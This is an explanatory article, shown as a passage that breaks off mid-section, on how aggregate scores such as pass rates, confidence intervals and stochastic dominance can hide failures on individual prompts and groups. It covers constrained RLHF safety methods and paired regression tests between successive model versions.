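# Aggregate guarantees on AI scores and the failures they hide on individual prompts and groups

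## What a guarantee over scores promises

An aggregate guarantee is a claim about an AI model's scores over many prompts taken together, such as "the model handles 95% of harmful requests safely" or "the new version scores higher on average than the old one". Developers rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model, and regulators and customers treat them as evidence that it is fit for use. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls AI evaluations the primary evidence for deploying generative AI in high-stakes domains. But an aggregate guarantee can be true and well supported while the model gets worse for some of its users, because gains on common prompts can outweigh losses on rare ones.

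### Prompts, answers and scores

A prompt is the input a user or a program sends to a language model, such as a question, an instruction, or a document with a request attached. The model's output is the answer. To test the model, an evaluator collects its answers to a set of prompts and gives each answer a number, called a score if higher is better and a loss if higher is worse. The simplest score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its average is the pass rate.

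A score can come from a person, a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or another language model with a grading rubric. Developers also use reward models, which they train to predict human ratings. According to Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, most developers derive the reward from pairwise comparisons, in which people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This means the comparisons determine how answers to the same prompt rank, but they don't determine whether a reward of 3 on a chemistry question is as good as a reward of 3 on a request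 for a poem, which anyone who averages rewards over prompts has to assume.

Averaging can also happen within a single score. Developers often combine several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, into one weighted sum, and Bao and colleagues point out that a high value on one quality can then hide a critical violation on another.

The prompt distribution is the probability with which each prompt occurs. A test set's distribution may deliberately be very different from that of real use. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within its safety policies. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A 10% error rate on such a test would not imply that one in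 ten real conversations goes wrong.

Once every answer has a score, the evaluator can pool the scores and summarize them. Suppose ten answers score 2, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. The mean is 7.4. A quantile is the score below which a given share of all scores fall. Two of the ten scores fall below 7, so 7 is the 20% quantile. The pooled score distribution shows how often each score occurs, but not which prompt each score came from. The mean and every quantile would therefore be the same whether the 2 was for a question about film trivia or one about chest pain.

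### An average that rises while two groups lose

Suppose 90% of the prompts an assistant receives are everyday requests in a widely spoken language, 8% are in a less common language and 2% are medical emergencies. The developer trains a new version and compares it with the old one.

| Group | Share of prompts | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Change in passes per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
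| Everyday | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | +450 |
| Less common language | 8% | 0.80 | 0.70 | −80 |
| Medical emergency | 2% | 0.90 | 0.50 | −80 |
| All prompts | 100% | 0.892 | 0.921 | +290 |

The overall rate weights each group's rate by its share of prompts. For the old version, that gives 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.892. The same calculation gives 0.921 for the new version, an improvement of 2.9 percentage points. But in every 10,000 prompts, the new version fails 100 emergency prompts, while the old version failed 20.

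A correctly calculated mean can hide failures in a small group because it counts each prompt once, so each group affects it in proportion to its size. The stakes of an answer affect the mean only if the score reflects them. Bao and colleagues describe the same effect in alignment benchmarks, which combine results across people, contexts and conversational turns, so a high mean can hide harms to minorities.

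### Two sources of chance

The new version's rate of 0.50 on emergencies is also an average, and two quite different models could produce it. A language model often gives different answers to the same question because it picks each successive piece of text at random from weighted candidates. A score therefore depends both on which prompt happens to arrive and on which answer the model happens to sample for it.

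A prompt x comes from the prompt distribution, the model samples an answer y, and the answer gets a score s(x, y). The prompt's mean score, m(x), is the average of s(x, y) over the model's possible answers to x. The aggregate mean is the average of m(x) over the prompt distribution.

Suppose one model passes half of the emergency prompts every time and fails the other half every time, while a second passes each emergency prompt with probability one half. Both models have a pass rate of 0.50 and identical pooled distributions, but they are very different for the user. If the first model always fails on questions about infants, for example, a parent gains nothing by asking again. The second model might well answer correctly on the second try, though the parent may have no way of knowing which answer to believe.

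Statisticians separate the two kinds of chance with the law of total variance:

variance of all scores = variance of m(x) across prompts + average variance of scores within a prompt

The left side is 0.25 in both cases. All of it comes from the first term for the model with fixed failures, and from the second term for the erratic model. An evaluator who collects one answer per prompt cannot tell the two models apart. Two answers per prompt make it easy, because the first model passes both times on 50% of the prompts and the second on only about 25%.

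Some developers do run repeated tests. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. This is a much stricter standard than an average over attempts. If attempts are independent and a model resists each one with probability 0.99, it resists all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time.

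### What "with 95% confidence" covers

Evaluators test a sample of prompts, so the pass rate they compute is an estimate, and careful evaluators report a confidence interval with it. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates in its jailbreak tests. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random and the new version of the assistant passes 9,210. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of prompts. Here the margin is about half a percentage point, so the interval runs from 91.6% to 92.6%.

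The 95% describes the procedure. If the evaluator drew many fresh test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true overall pass rate. This does not mean that the model is 95% reliable, or that a given user has a 95% chance of a good answer. The interval can be correct even if the model fails a particular prompt every time. Testing a million prompts would shrink the margin on the overall pass rate to about 0.05 percentage points, but the model would still fail that prompt every time and get half of the emergencies wrong.

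### Five scopes of a claim

Guarantees differ in how much they pool. A claim *on average*, such as "the pass rate over all prompts is at least 0.9", pools the scores from every prompt. The new version of the assistant meets this guarantee, and the old one just misses it at 0.892.

A claim *for the whole distribution* covers all the quantiles at once. The developer might claim that the new version's scores are at least as high as the old version's at every quantile, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. For graded scores, this is much stronger than a claim about a single quantile, but it still describes only the pooled list of scores. With pass-or-fail scores, the pass rate fixes the entire distribution, so the new version meets this standard whenever its pass rate is at least as high as the old version's.

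A claim *for each group*, such as "the pass rate is at least 0.8 in each of the three groups", reverses the verdict. The old version meets this claim, while the new version falls short in two groups. Such a claim covers only the groups on the evaluator's list, and within each group it is still a claim about an average.

A per-prompt guarantee would mean that every prompt has at least a 0.8 chance of a passing answer. None of the figures in the table could establish this for either version. A per-answer guarantee involves no averaging and would mean that the answer now on the user's screen is correct, or harmless. A person with a medical emergency wants this guarantee, which is the hardest to supply. The standard guarantee of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach error rates to predictions, is also an average over prompts, so it provides neither.

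If every answer scores at least t, then the average score is also at least t for every prompt, every group, and the whole set of prompts. An average of at least t over a broader set does not generally guarantee the same for its parts. With pass-or-fail scores, however, the overall failure rate limits the failure rate of each group. If the overall failure rate is f and a group makes up a share w of the prompts, the group's failure rate is at most f/w, because the group cannot contain more failures than there are in total.

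This bound is useful for the everyday prompts. The new version fails 7.9% of all prompts, so its failure rate on everyday prompts is at most 0.079/0.9, or about 0.088, and its pass rate on them is at least 0.91, however the failures are distributed. The bound is weaker for smaller groups. For the emergencies it is 0.079/0.02, or almost 4, which rules nothing out because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. The assistant could fail every emergency prompt and still have an overall pass rate of 0.921. To guarantee a pass rate of 0.9 on emergencies from the overall rate alone, the developer would need an overall rate of 99.8%.

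Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping the result for each prompt. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish results for each test item, and they compare an aggregate benchmark score to an exam average reported without the evidence needed to judge the exam. Their main worry is whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. When average accuracy rises on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, readers cannot tell from the average alone whether models have become more capable, the items have become too easy, or the answers have leaked into the training data. If the test set contains enough emergencies, anyone could also use these records to compute a separate rate for them afterwards, which is impossible from 0.921 alone.

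### A pooled safety rate in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains a good example of a pooled rate. (A newer version followed in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The company sent its models single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. It calls this share the overall harmless response rate.

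| Where the model ran | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 96.94% (± 0.21%) |
| claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |

Other developers build on the model through the API, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The two rows show that Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt and better with one, so even the average applies only to a particular configuration.

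These figures are averages over this whole set of prompts, and the ± applies to those averages. Suppose, for illustration, that the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts. One area could then have a failure rate of up to 85% while the overall rate stayed at 5.33%.

Anthropic does report some results by area in the text. Fable 5.1's rate on the API is almost two percentage points lower than Opus 5's, and most of the gap comes from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. On harmful requests about child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on the API. A reader who saw only the headline rate of 94.67% would worry too much about child safety and too little about drugs.

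How worrying the model's failures on drug prompts are depends on what counts as a failure. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading was deliberately conservative, so procedural detail like this could count against the model even when the response discouraged drug use. A pass rate gives such a failure the same weight as detailed help with an attack. Measures of the tail, such as the average severity of the worst 1% of answers, are designed to distinguish between them.

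Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's performance on its standard safety evaluations as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. In multi-turn conversations, the new model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations.

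## How the score distribution can improve while some prompts get worse

Developers use average scores to train models as well as to report results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher average score from a reward model over a set of training prompts, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure does not specifically address harmful answers, so researchers have added safety constraints to it. Most of these constraints also pool all the prompts, limiting either the average score or the whole distribution of scores. A model can satisfy either kind of constraint while getting worse on a particular prompt.

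### A limit on the average cost

The best-known constraint comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers, on the harm judgements. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

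The obvious goal is to maximize the average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model might give. Dai and colleagues write down this problem and then relax it, because guaranteeing the safety of all possible answers "is not straightforward using RL methods". Their relaxed constraint is

average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where the average runs over prompts and sampled answers, and the developer chooses d to make the limit stricter or looser. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for the relaxation. It has also lasted: *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective.

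Safe RLHF maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, and it adjusts the weight λ during training. Because the relaxed constraint limits only the average cost, λ rises while that average is above the limit. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness, however many harmful answers remain.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

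Training on the safe and unsafe labels makes C roughly the log-odds that a crowdworker would mark the answer unsafe. On that reading, a cost of −10 means a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of being marked unsafe by less than a percentage point. But it lowers the average cost enough to offset raising another answer's cost from 0 to 5, which increases that answer's chance of being marked unsafe from 50% to 99.3%.

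A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, would rule out this example, since half of the answers are unsafe. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies such constraints to fine-tuning. But the probability of a violation over all prompts is an average, like a pass rate, so a rare prompt can still fail every time.

### Removing the credit for very safe answers

Peng and colleagues' own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates the limit. Since no rectified cost is negative, the average can be zero only if the model has no chance of giving an unsafe answer to any training prompt. They use this to prove that the problem with rectified costs is equivalent to the original one, which required every answer to be safe.

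In each training step, RePO separates the sampled answers into safe and unsafe. The safe answers contribute only to helpfulness. For the unsafe answers, the update weighs helpfulness against cost, and the weight on cost never falls during training.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. GPT-4 also judged answers, mostly to other prompts.

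| Model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the mean cost well below zero, but almost one in four answers was unsafe. RePO did better on both measures. It also slightly raised the model's helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

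It is less clear how much of the gain comes from protecting individual prompts, because RePO also lowered the mean cost. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama3.2-3B had almost the same mean cost and almost the same share of safe answers. RePO's main advantage may be that it keeps training the model to be safer after Safe RLHF has stopped doing so. This is consistent with another experiment by Peng and colleagues, which started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

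RePO still penalizes an average over the training prompts. The proof of equivalence lets the penalty's weight grow without limit, but Peng and colleagues cap it in practice. If a prompt makes up one in 10,000 training prompts and its answer has a cost of 5, it adds only 0.0005 to the average penalty, which a small gain in reward on common prompts can outweigh. RePO also doesn't compare a prompt's cost with its earlier cost, so a rise from −10 to −0.1 incurs no penalty.

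Finally, the penalty depends on the accuracy of the learned cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith. They attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to keywords and its training on comparisons. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the pressure to rank one harmless answer below another can push the lower-ranked answer across the boundary into unsafe. The opposite error would be more serious for RePO, because a harmful answer with a negative cost incurs no penalty.

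Pandit and colleagues train a different cost model, with costs between 0 and 1. They also use the max operation, but apply it to the average cost after subtracting the limit. With a limit of 0.4, two answers that cost 0.05 and 0.7 would incur no penalty, because their average is 0.375. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation, and argue that enforcing it for each answer would require a brittle optimization against the worst case. Their theorem therefore also bounds how far a trained model's average cost can exceed the limit. *SafeDPO* instead returns to the original safety objective and, under assumptions it describes as mild, derives an equivalent objective that developers can optimize directly.

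### High confidence in an average

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the average constraint on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test for this, in a method called HC-RLHF. They divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out set. During training they constrain the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the model is likely to pass the later test. They then collect the model's answers to the m held-out prompts and compute an upper bound on the true mean cost:

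upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level. If the bound is at or below the threshold, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with confidence set to 90%, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that violates the constraint. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that prompts in use resemble those in the test.

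The constraint only requires the mean cost to be below the threshold. Suppose that on 4,000 held-out prompts, 99% of the answers have a cost of −10 and 1% have a cost of +20. The mean is −9.7 and the 90% upper bound is about −9.64, so the model would pass with a threshold of zero, or even −9, despite giving 40 very harmful answers.

The experiments also measured mean cost. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose mean cost was above zero. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show how well the test catches bad models. Chittepu and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on Llama3.2-3B, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

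### Comparing whole distributions

A stronger requirement is first-order stochastic dominance. Let Q_old(q) be the q-quantile of the old model's costs, and Q_new(q) that of the new model's. The new cost distribution is at least as good as the old one if

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_old(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

When higher scores are better, the share of answers scoring below t must not rise for any cutoff t. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide exactly where an answer becomes unacceptable.

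Müller and Wiesel (2026) explain in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that one score distribution dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every increasing transformation of the scores. Dominance is therefore also attractive because anyone who prefers higher scores would prefer the dominant distribution, whether they care most about avoiding bad answers or getting excellent ones. Müller and Wiesel add that exact dominance is often too demanding. For instance, neither of two normal distributions with different spreads dominates the other, because the wider one has heavier tails. Training methods therefore penalize violations of dominance rather than forbidding them.

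*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to preference training. Its method, AOT, starts with a set of answers that people chose and a set that they rejected. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, which is the model before this training. AOT tries to make the rewards of the chosen answers dominate those of the rejected ones. It sorts the two lists of rewards separately, pairs them by rank from lowest to highest, and penalizes each pair in which the chosen answer's reward isn't far enough above the rejected one's. Pairing by rank solves an optimal transport problem, which is to find the way of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty.

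Sorting the rewards removes the link between each reward and its prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers have rewards of 1 and 2 on prompt A, and 5 and 0 on prompt B. The sorted lists are (1, 5) for the chosen answers and (0, 2) for the rejected ones, so the chosen answers are ahead at both ranks, by 1 and 3. But on prompt A, the model's reward is still higher for the rejected answer.

Melnyk and colleagues give two reasons for working with distributions. The first is that the good and bad answers in the data may belong to different prompts. This is a good reason, since a method that compares two answers to the same prompt can't use such data. They also argue that training on pairs doesn't produce a preference at the level of the distribution. That can only be true when training is imperfect, because if the chosen answer had the higher reward on every prompt, the distribution of chosen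 rewards would dominate the distribution of rejected ones.

A version for paired data compares the new model's margins between chosen and rejected answers with the reference model's margins. It also sorts the two lists separately, so the margin on a given prompt can still shrink.

Before training, the model Merlinite-7B scored 17.1% on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. Its score rose to 27.4% with the standard pairwise method (DPO) and to 31.3% after training on a paired dataset with the unpaired version of AOT, which ignores the pairing. On six other benchmarks, AOT and DPO scored within about a point of each other. These figures are all averages, so they don't show whether AOT made the model's answers to any particular prompt worse.

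### Dominance as a safety constraint

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, bring dominance to the costs of Safe RLHF. They object that the mean is a single statistic, which can look good despite rare but severe harms, such as toxic answers or leaks of private data. Their method, RAD, compares the new model's cost distribution with that of a reference model. It uses two quantities:

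G = average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0)

L = average over q of max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0)

G is the total improvement at the quantiles where the new model scores better, and L is the total deterioration at the others. Dominance means that L = 0, but RAD's constraint is G ≥ κ, where κ is a positive number that the developer picks.

This constraint does not guarantee any improvement. Mean cost falls by G − L from the reference model to the new one, so a lower bound on G only helps if L is small. Suppose the reference model's two answers both have a cost of 0, and the new model's answers have costs of −30 and +40. Then G is 15, which satisfies a constraint with κ = 10. But L is 20, so the mean cost rises from 0 to 5, and the worst cost rises from 0 to 40.

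Chittepu and colleagues include this condition in their result, which promises an improvement of κ if the "reverse violations", measured by L, vanish. They observe that L typically approaches zero as training converges, but a developer who wants the guarantee would have to measure L for the finished model. Müller and Wiesel offer a way to judge L, which is to find the smallest γ such that L ≤ γG. A γ of 0 is full dominance, and a γ of 1 means only that the mean has not got worse. In the example, γ would have to be 4/3, so the new model's mean is worse than the old model's.

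RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. One variant uses the weights of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and compared each result with Safe RLHF. They set κ to 10 and Safe RLHF's cost limit to −10. The reference model's mean cost was about zero, so these values gave both methods a similar target for lowering the mean.

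| Method | Answers safe | Advantage over Safe RLHF, unweighted | Advantage over Safe RLHF, with the variant's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% (± 5) | +7.92 (± 11.23) | +7.92 (± 11.23) |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | −12.54 (± 2.80) | +56.61 (± 10.39) |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% (± 1) | +8.18 (± 11.04) | +22.16 (± 10.04) |

The figures are means over three training runs, with standard deviations. The weights are unnormalized, so readers can compare the signs in the last two columns but not the sizes.

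The CVaR variant had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF (+56.61) but a higher mean cost (−12.54). Neither model's distribution dominates the other's, since a dominant one would be at least as good on both measures. Despite its worse mean, the CVaR variant gave safe answers more often. This looks like safety compensation again, because Safe RLHF gets credit for lowering the cost of answers that are already harmless, while the CVaR weights ignore everything outside the worst tenth.

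The results for RAD as a whole are mixed. Only five of the seven variants gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper says that RAD models consistently beat the baselines on this measure. The variant with equal weights, which is the closest to plain dominance, was slightly behind Safe RLHF. The CVaR variant also earned lower helpfulness rewards than Safe RLHF in most comparisons.

### A better distribution with a worse prompt

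Now suppose a new model achieves full dominance, with L = 0. Its score on one prompt can still be much lower than the old model's. Two equally common prompts are enough to show this, if each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

| | Old cost | New cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Sorted costs | 0, 1 | 0, 0.9 | 0, −0.1 |

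The lower half of the distribution stays at 0 and the upper half falls from 1 to 0.9, so the new distribution dominates the old one. But prompt A's score has worsened by 0.9, almost the entire range of the scale. Any rule that uses only the two pooled distributions must accept this change if it accepts the harmless one in which A stays at 0 and B falls to 0.9, because the pooled distributions are the same in both cases.

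The new model can also be worse on more than half of the prompts. Suppose the old model's losses on 100 prompts are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100. With the new model, the loss on each of the first 99 prompts rises by 0.9, and the loss on the last falls from 100 to 0.9. The sorted new losses are 0.9, 1.9, 2.9, ..., 99.9, so the new model is better by 0.1 at every rank even though it is worse on 99% of the prompts.

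The example with A and B also depends on how costs compare across prompts, and pairwise comparisons of answers don't determine this. If every cost for prompt A were 5 higher, the pooled costs would be 1 and 5 for the old model and 0 and 5.9 for the new one, so the new model would no longer dominate. This can happen because the shift applies only to prompt A. Applying the same transformation to all prompts preserves dominance.

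A 1965 theorem of Volker Strassen shows what dominance does guarantee. In terms of costs, and in the form that Müller and Wiesel use, the new distribution dominates the old one exactly when there is *some* pairing of old costs with new costs in which no new cost is higher than its partner. The pairing, called a coupling, must use all of both distributions.

For costs on a single scale, we can find such a pairing by matching equal ranks, as AOT does. In the example, this pairs the old cost of A with the new cost of B (0 and 0), and the old cost of B with the new cost of A (1 and 0.9), so neither new cost exceeds its old partner. Conversely, if no new cost exceeds its old partner, then whenever a new cost is above some cutoff, its partner is too, so the share of costs above the cutoff can't have risen.

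A person who sends prompt A is affected by the change in A's own score, which goes from 0 to 0.9. Strassen's theorem guarantees that some pairing has no losses, but the pairing that matches each prompt with itself may still have them. Whether it is acceptable for B to gain at A's expense is an ethical question outside the theorem's scope.

### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

Dominance can also hold within each group of prompts, or for each prompt across the answers the model might give. Together with dominance over all prompts and the comparison of means, this gives four conditions. If both models face the same prompts with the same probabilities, each condition implies the ones above it in the table.

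| Condition on the new model | Case that meets it but fails the next condition |
|---|---|
| Mean cost does not rise | Costs go from 2 and 2 to −10 and 5 |
| Pooled costs dominate | A goes from 0 to 0.9 and B from 1 to 0, with A and B in different groups |
| Costs dominate within each group | The same change, with A and B in the same group |
| Costs dominate for each prompt | |

If the share of answers above any given cutoff does not rise for any prompt, it does not rise for any group, because a group's share is a weighted average over its prompts. It does not rise for the whole pool either, because the pool's share is a weighted average over groups. If no quantile rises, the mean cannot rise, because it is the average of the quantiles.

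The counterexamples show that none of these steps works in reverse. In the first, the mean falls from 2 to −2.5, but the highest cost rises from 2 to 5, so dominance fails. The other two use the same pair of prompts. If A is in Hindi and B is in English, a test by language shows that the Hindi scores got worse. If both are in English, the test shows that the English distribution improved and misses the deterioration on A. How much a group condition protects a prompt therefore depends on how finely the developer divides the prompts.

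Training with separate targets for groups doesn't ensure that each group improves. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides training examples by language, type of conversation, type of response and length, and sets a separate target for each category. With the small model Gemma-2-2B, its preference training scored 0.731 in English on a combined measure of usefulness and naturalness, compared with 0.138 for ordinary fine-tuning. In Chinese it scored only 0.245, compared with 0.489 for ordinary fine-tuning. The simple average of the two languages rose from 0.31 to 0.49 even though the Chinese score halved.

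Even dominance on every prompt does not guarantee that each new answer is at least as good as the old one. Suppose that the old model's answer to a prompt has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the new model's answer has a loss of 0 or 0.9, also with equal probability. The new model dominates on this prompt. But if the two models sample their answers independently, there is a one in four chance that the old answer has a loss of 0 and the new one has a loss of 0.9.

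## Counting the prompts and users that get worse

To find out which prompts got worse, an evaluator has to keep each prompt's old and new scores together. In a paired test, both models answer the same prompts and the evaluator compares the results prompt by prompt. With pass-or-fail scores there are four possibilities: both models pass, both fail, only the new one passes (a gain), or only the old one passes (a regression). Two sums then describe the change:

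net change = gains − regressions

churn = gains + regressions

The pass rate reflects only the net change. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used these quantities to study new instructions rather than new models. They had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, used to classify statements under the US law of hearsay. On 49 test items, the new instructions fixed eight wrong answers and broke nine right ones, so 17 results changed but the number of correct answers fell by only one.

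### Why one answer per model is not enough

Mitra and Mahmud collected one answer per item, so some of those 17 changes may be due to chance. If the old model passes a prompt with probability p_old and the new one with probability p_new, sampling one answer from each shows an apparent regression with probability p_old × (1 − p_new). When both models pass half the time, this is 25%, although nothing has changed. When the pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a single comparison shows a regression only 45% of the time.

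*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both kinds of error by comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on about 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Comparing one answer per model suggested that performance had changed on 329 questions, but comparing ten sampled answers per model showed no reliable change on 83 of these (25%). The single-answer comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the ten-answer comparison classified as changed.

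Even with ten answers per question, chance can make many questions look changed. Under Cacioli's rule, a question counted as changed if its pass rate moved by at least two answers out of ten. If both versions pass a question half the time, a difference that large appears by chance in about half of all comparisons.

### Fifty answers per question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used far more answers, collecting 50 for each of 900 items from each of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. They kept all settings the same, as a company would if it switched its product to a newer model and changed nothing else.

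Xu and Wu counted an item as a reliable regression if it met two conditions. First, the difference between the two models had to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. For each item, this test calculates how often randomly dividing the models' 100 answers into two sets of 50 would split the passes at least as unevenly as the models did. Hundreds of such tests will produce some low p-values by chance, so Xu and Wu applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items. Second, the pass rate had to fall by at least 20 percentage points, or ten answers out of 50.

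The test is better at detecting changes on items that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The p-value is about 0.001 for a fall from 50 passes to 40, but about 0.07 for a fall from 30 to 20. So some real regressions on erratic items will be among the 8% to 25% that Xu and Wu classified as inconclusive.

They also checked the whole procedure on data with no real differences between the models. They pooled the two models' answers to each item, reassigned the model labels at random and reran the classification. It flagged no items in at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles.

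| New model | Test | Change in mean pass rate (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, after GPT-5.4 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

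GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Omni-MATH but did reliably worse on six of the 100 problems. On IFBench, 34 prompts improved, 25 got worse and others changed by smaller amounts, for a net gain of 1.9 points. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with Sol and found reliable improvements and regressions on all three tests.

The shares depend on how large a drop counts as a regression. With a minimum of 25 points, the share for GPT-5.5 falls from 6.0% to 3.0% on Omni-MATH, but only from 8.3% to 7.3% on IFBench.

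Comparing a single answer from each model would have been a poor way to find regressions. The nine comparisons contained 202 reliable regressions. When Xu and Wu drew one answer at random from each model, only 87 of the 202 looked like regressions, and ten looked like improvements. Of the 175 apparent regressions in these draws, only half were reliable.

These rates probably overstate how often an upgrade breaks everyday prompts, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that at least one model passed only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only two of 30 trial questions met this description.

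### Stable averages, unstable answers

A model's answers can also change when the model stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. For each question i, let Δᵢ be the pass rate with the extra text minus the pass rate without it. They then computed two measures:

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

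worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

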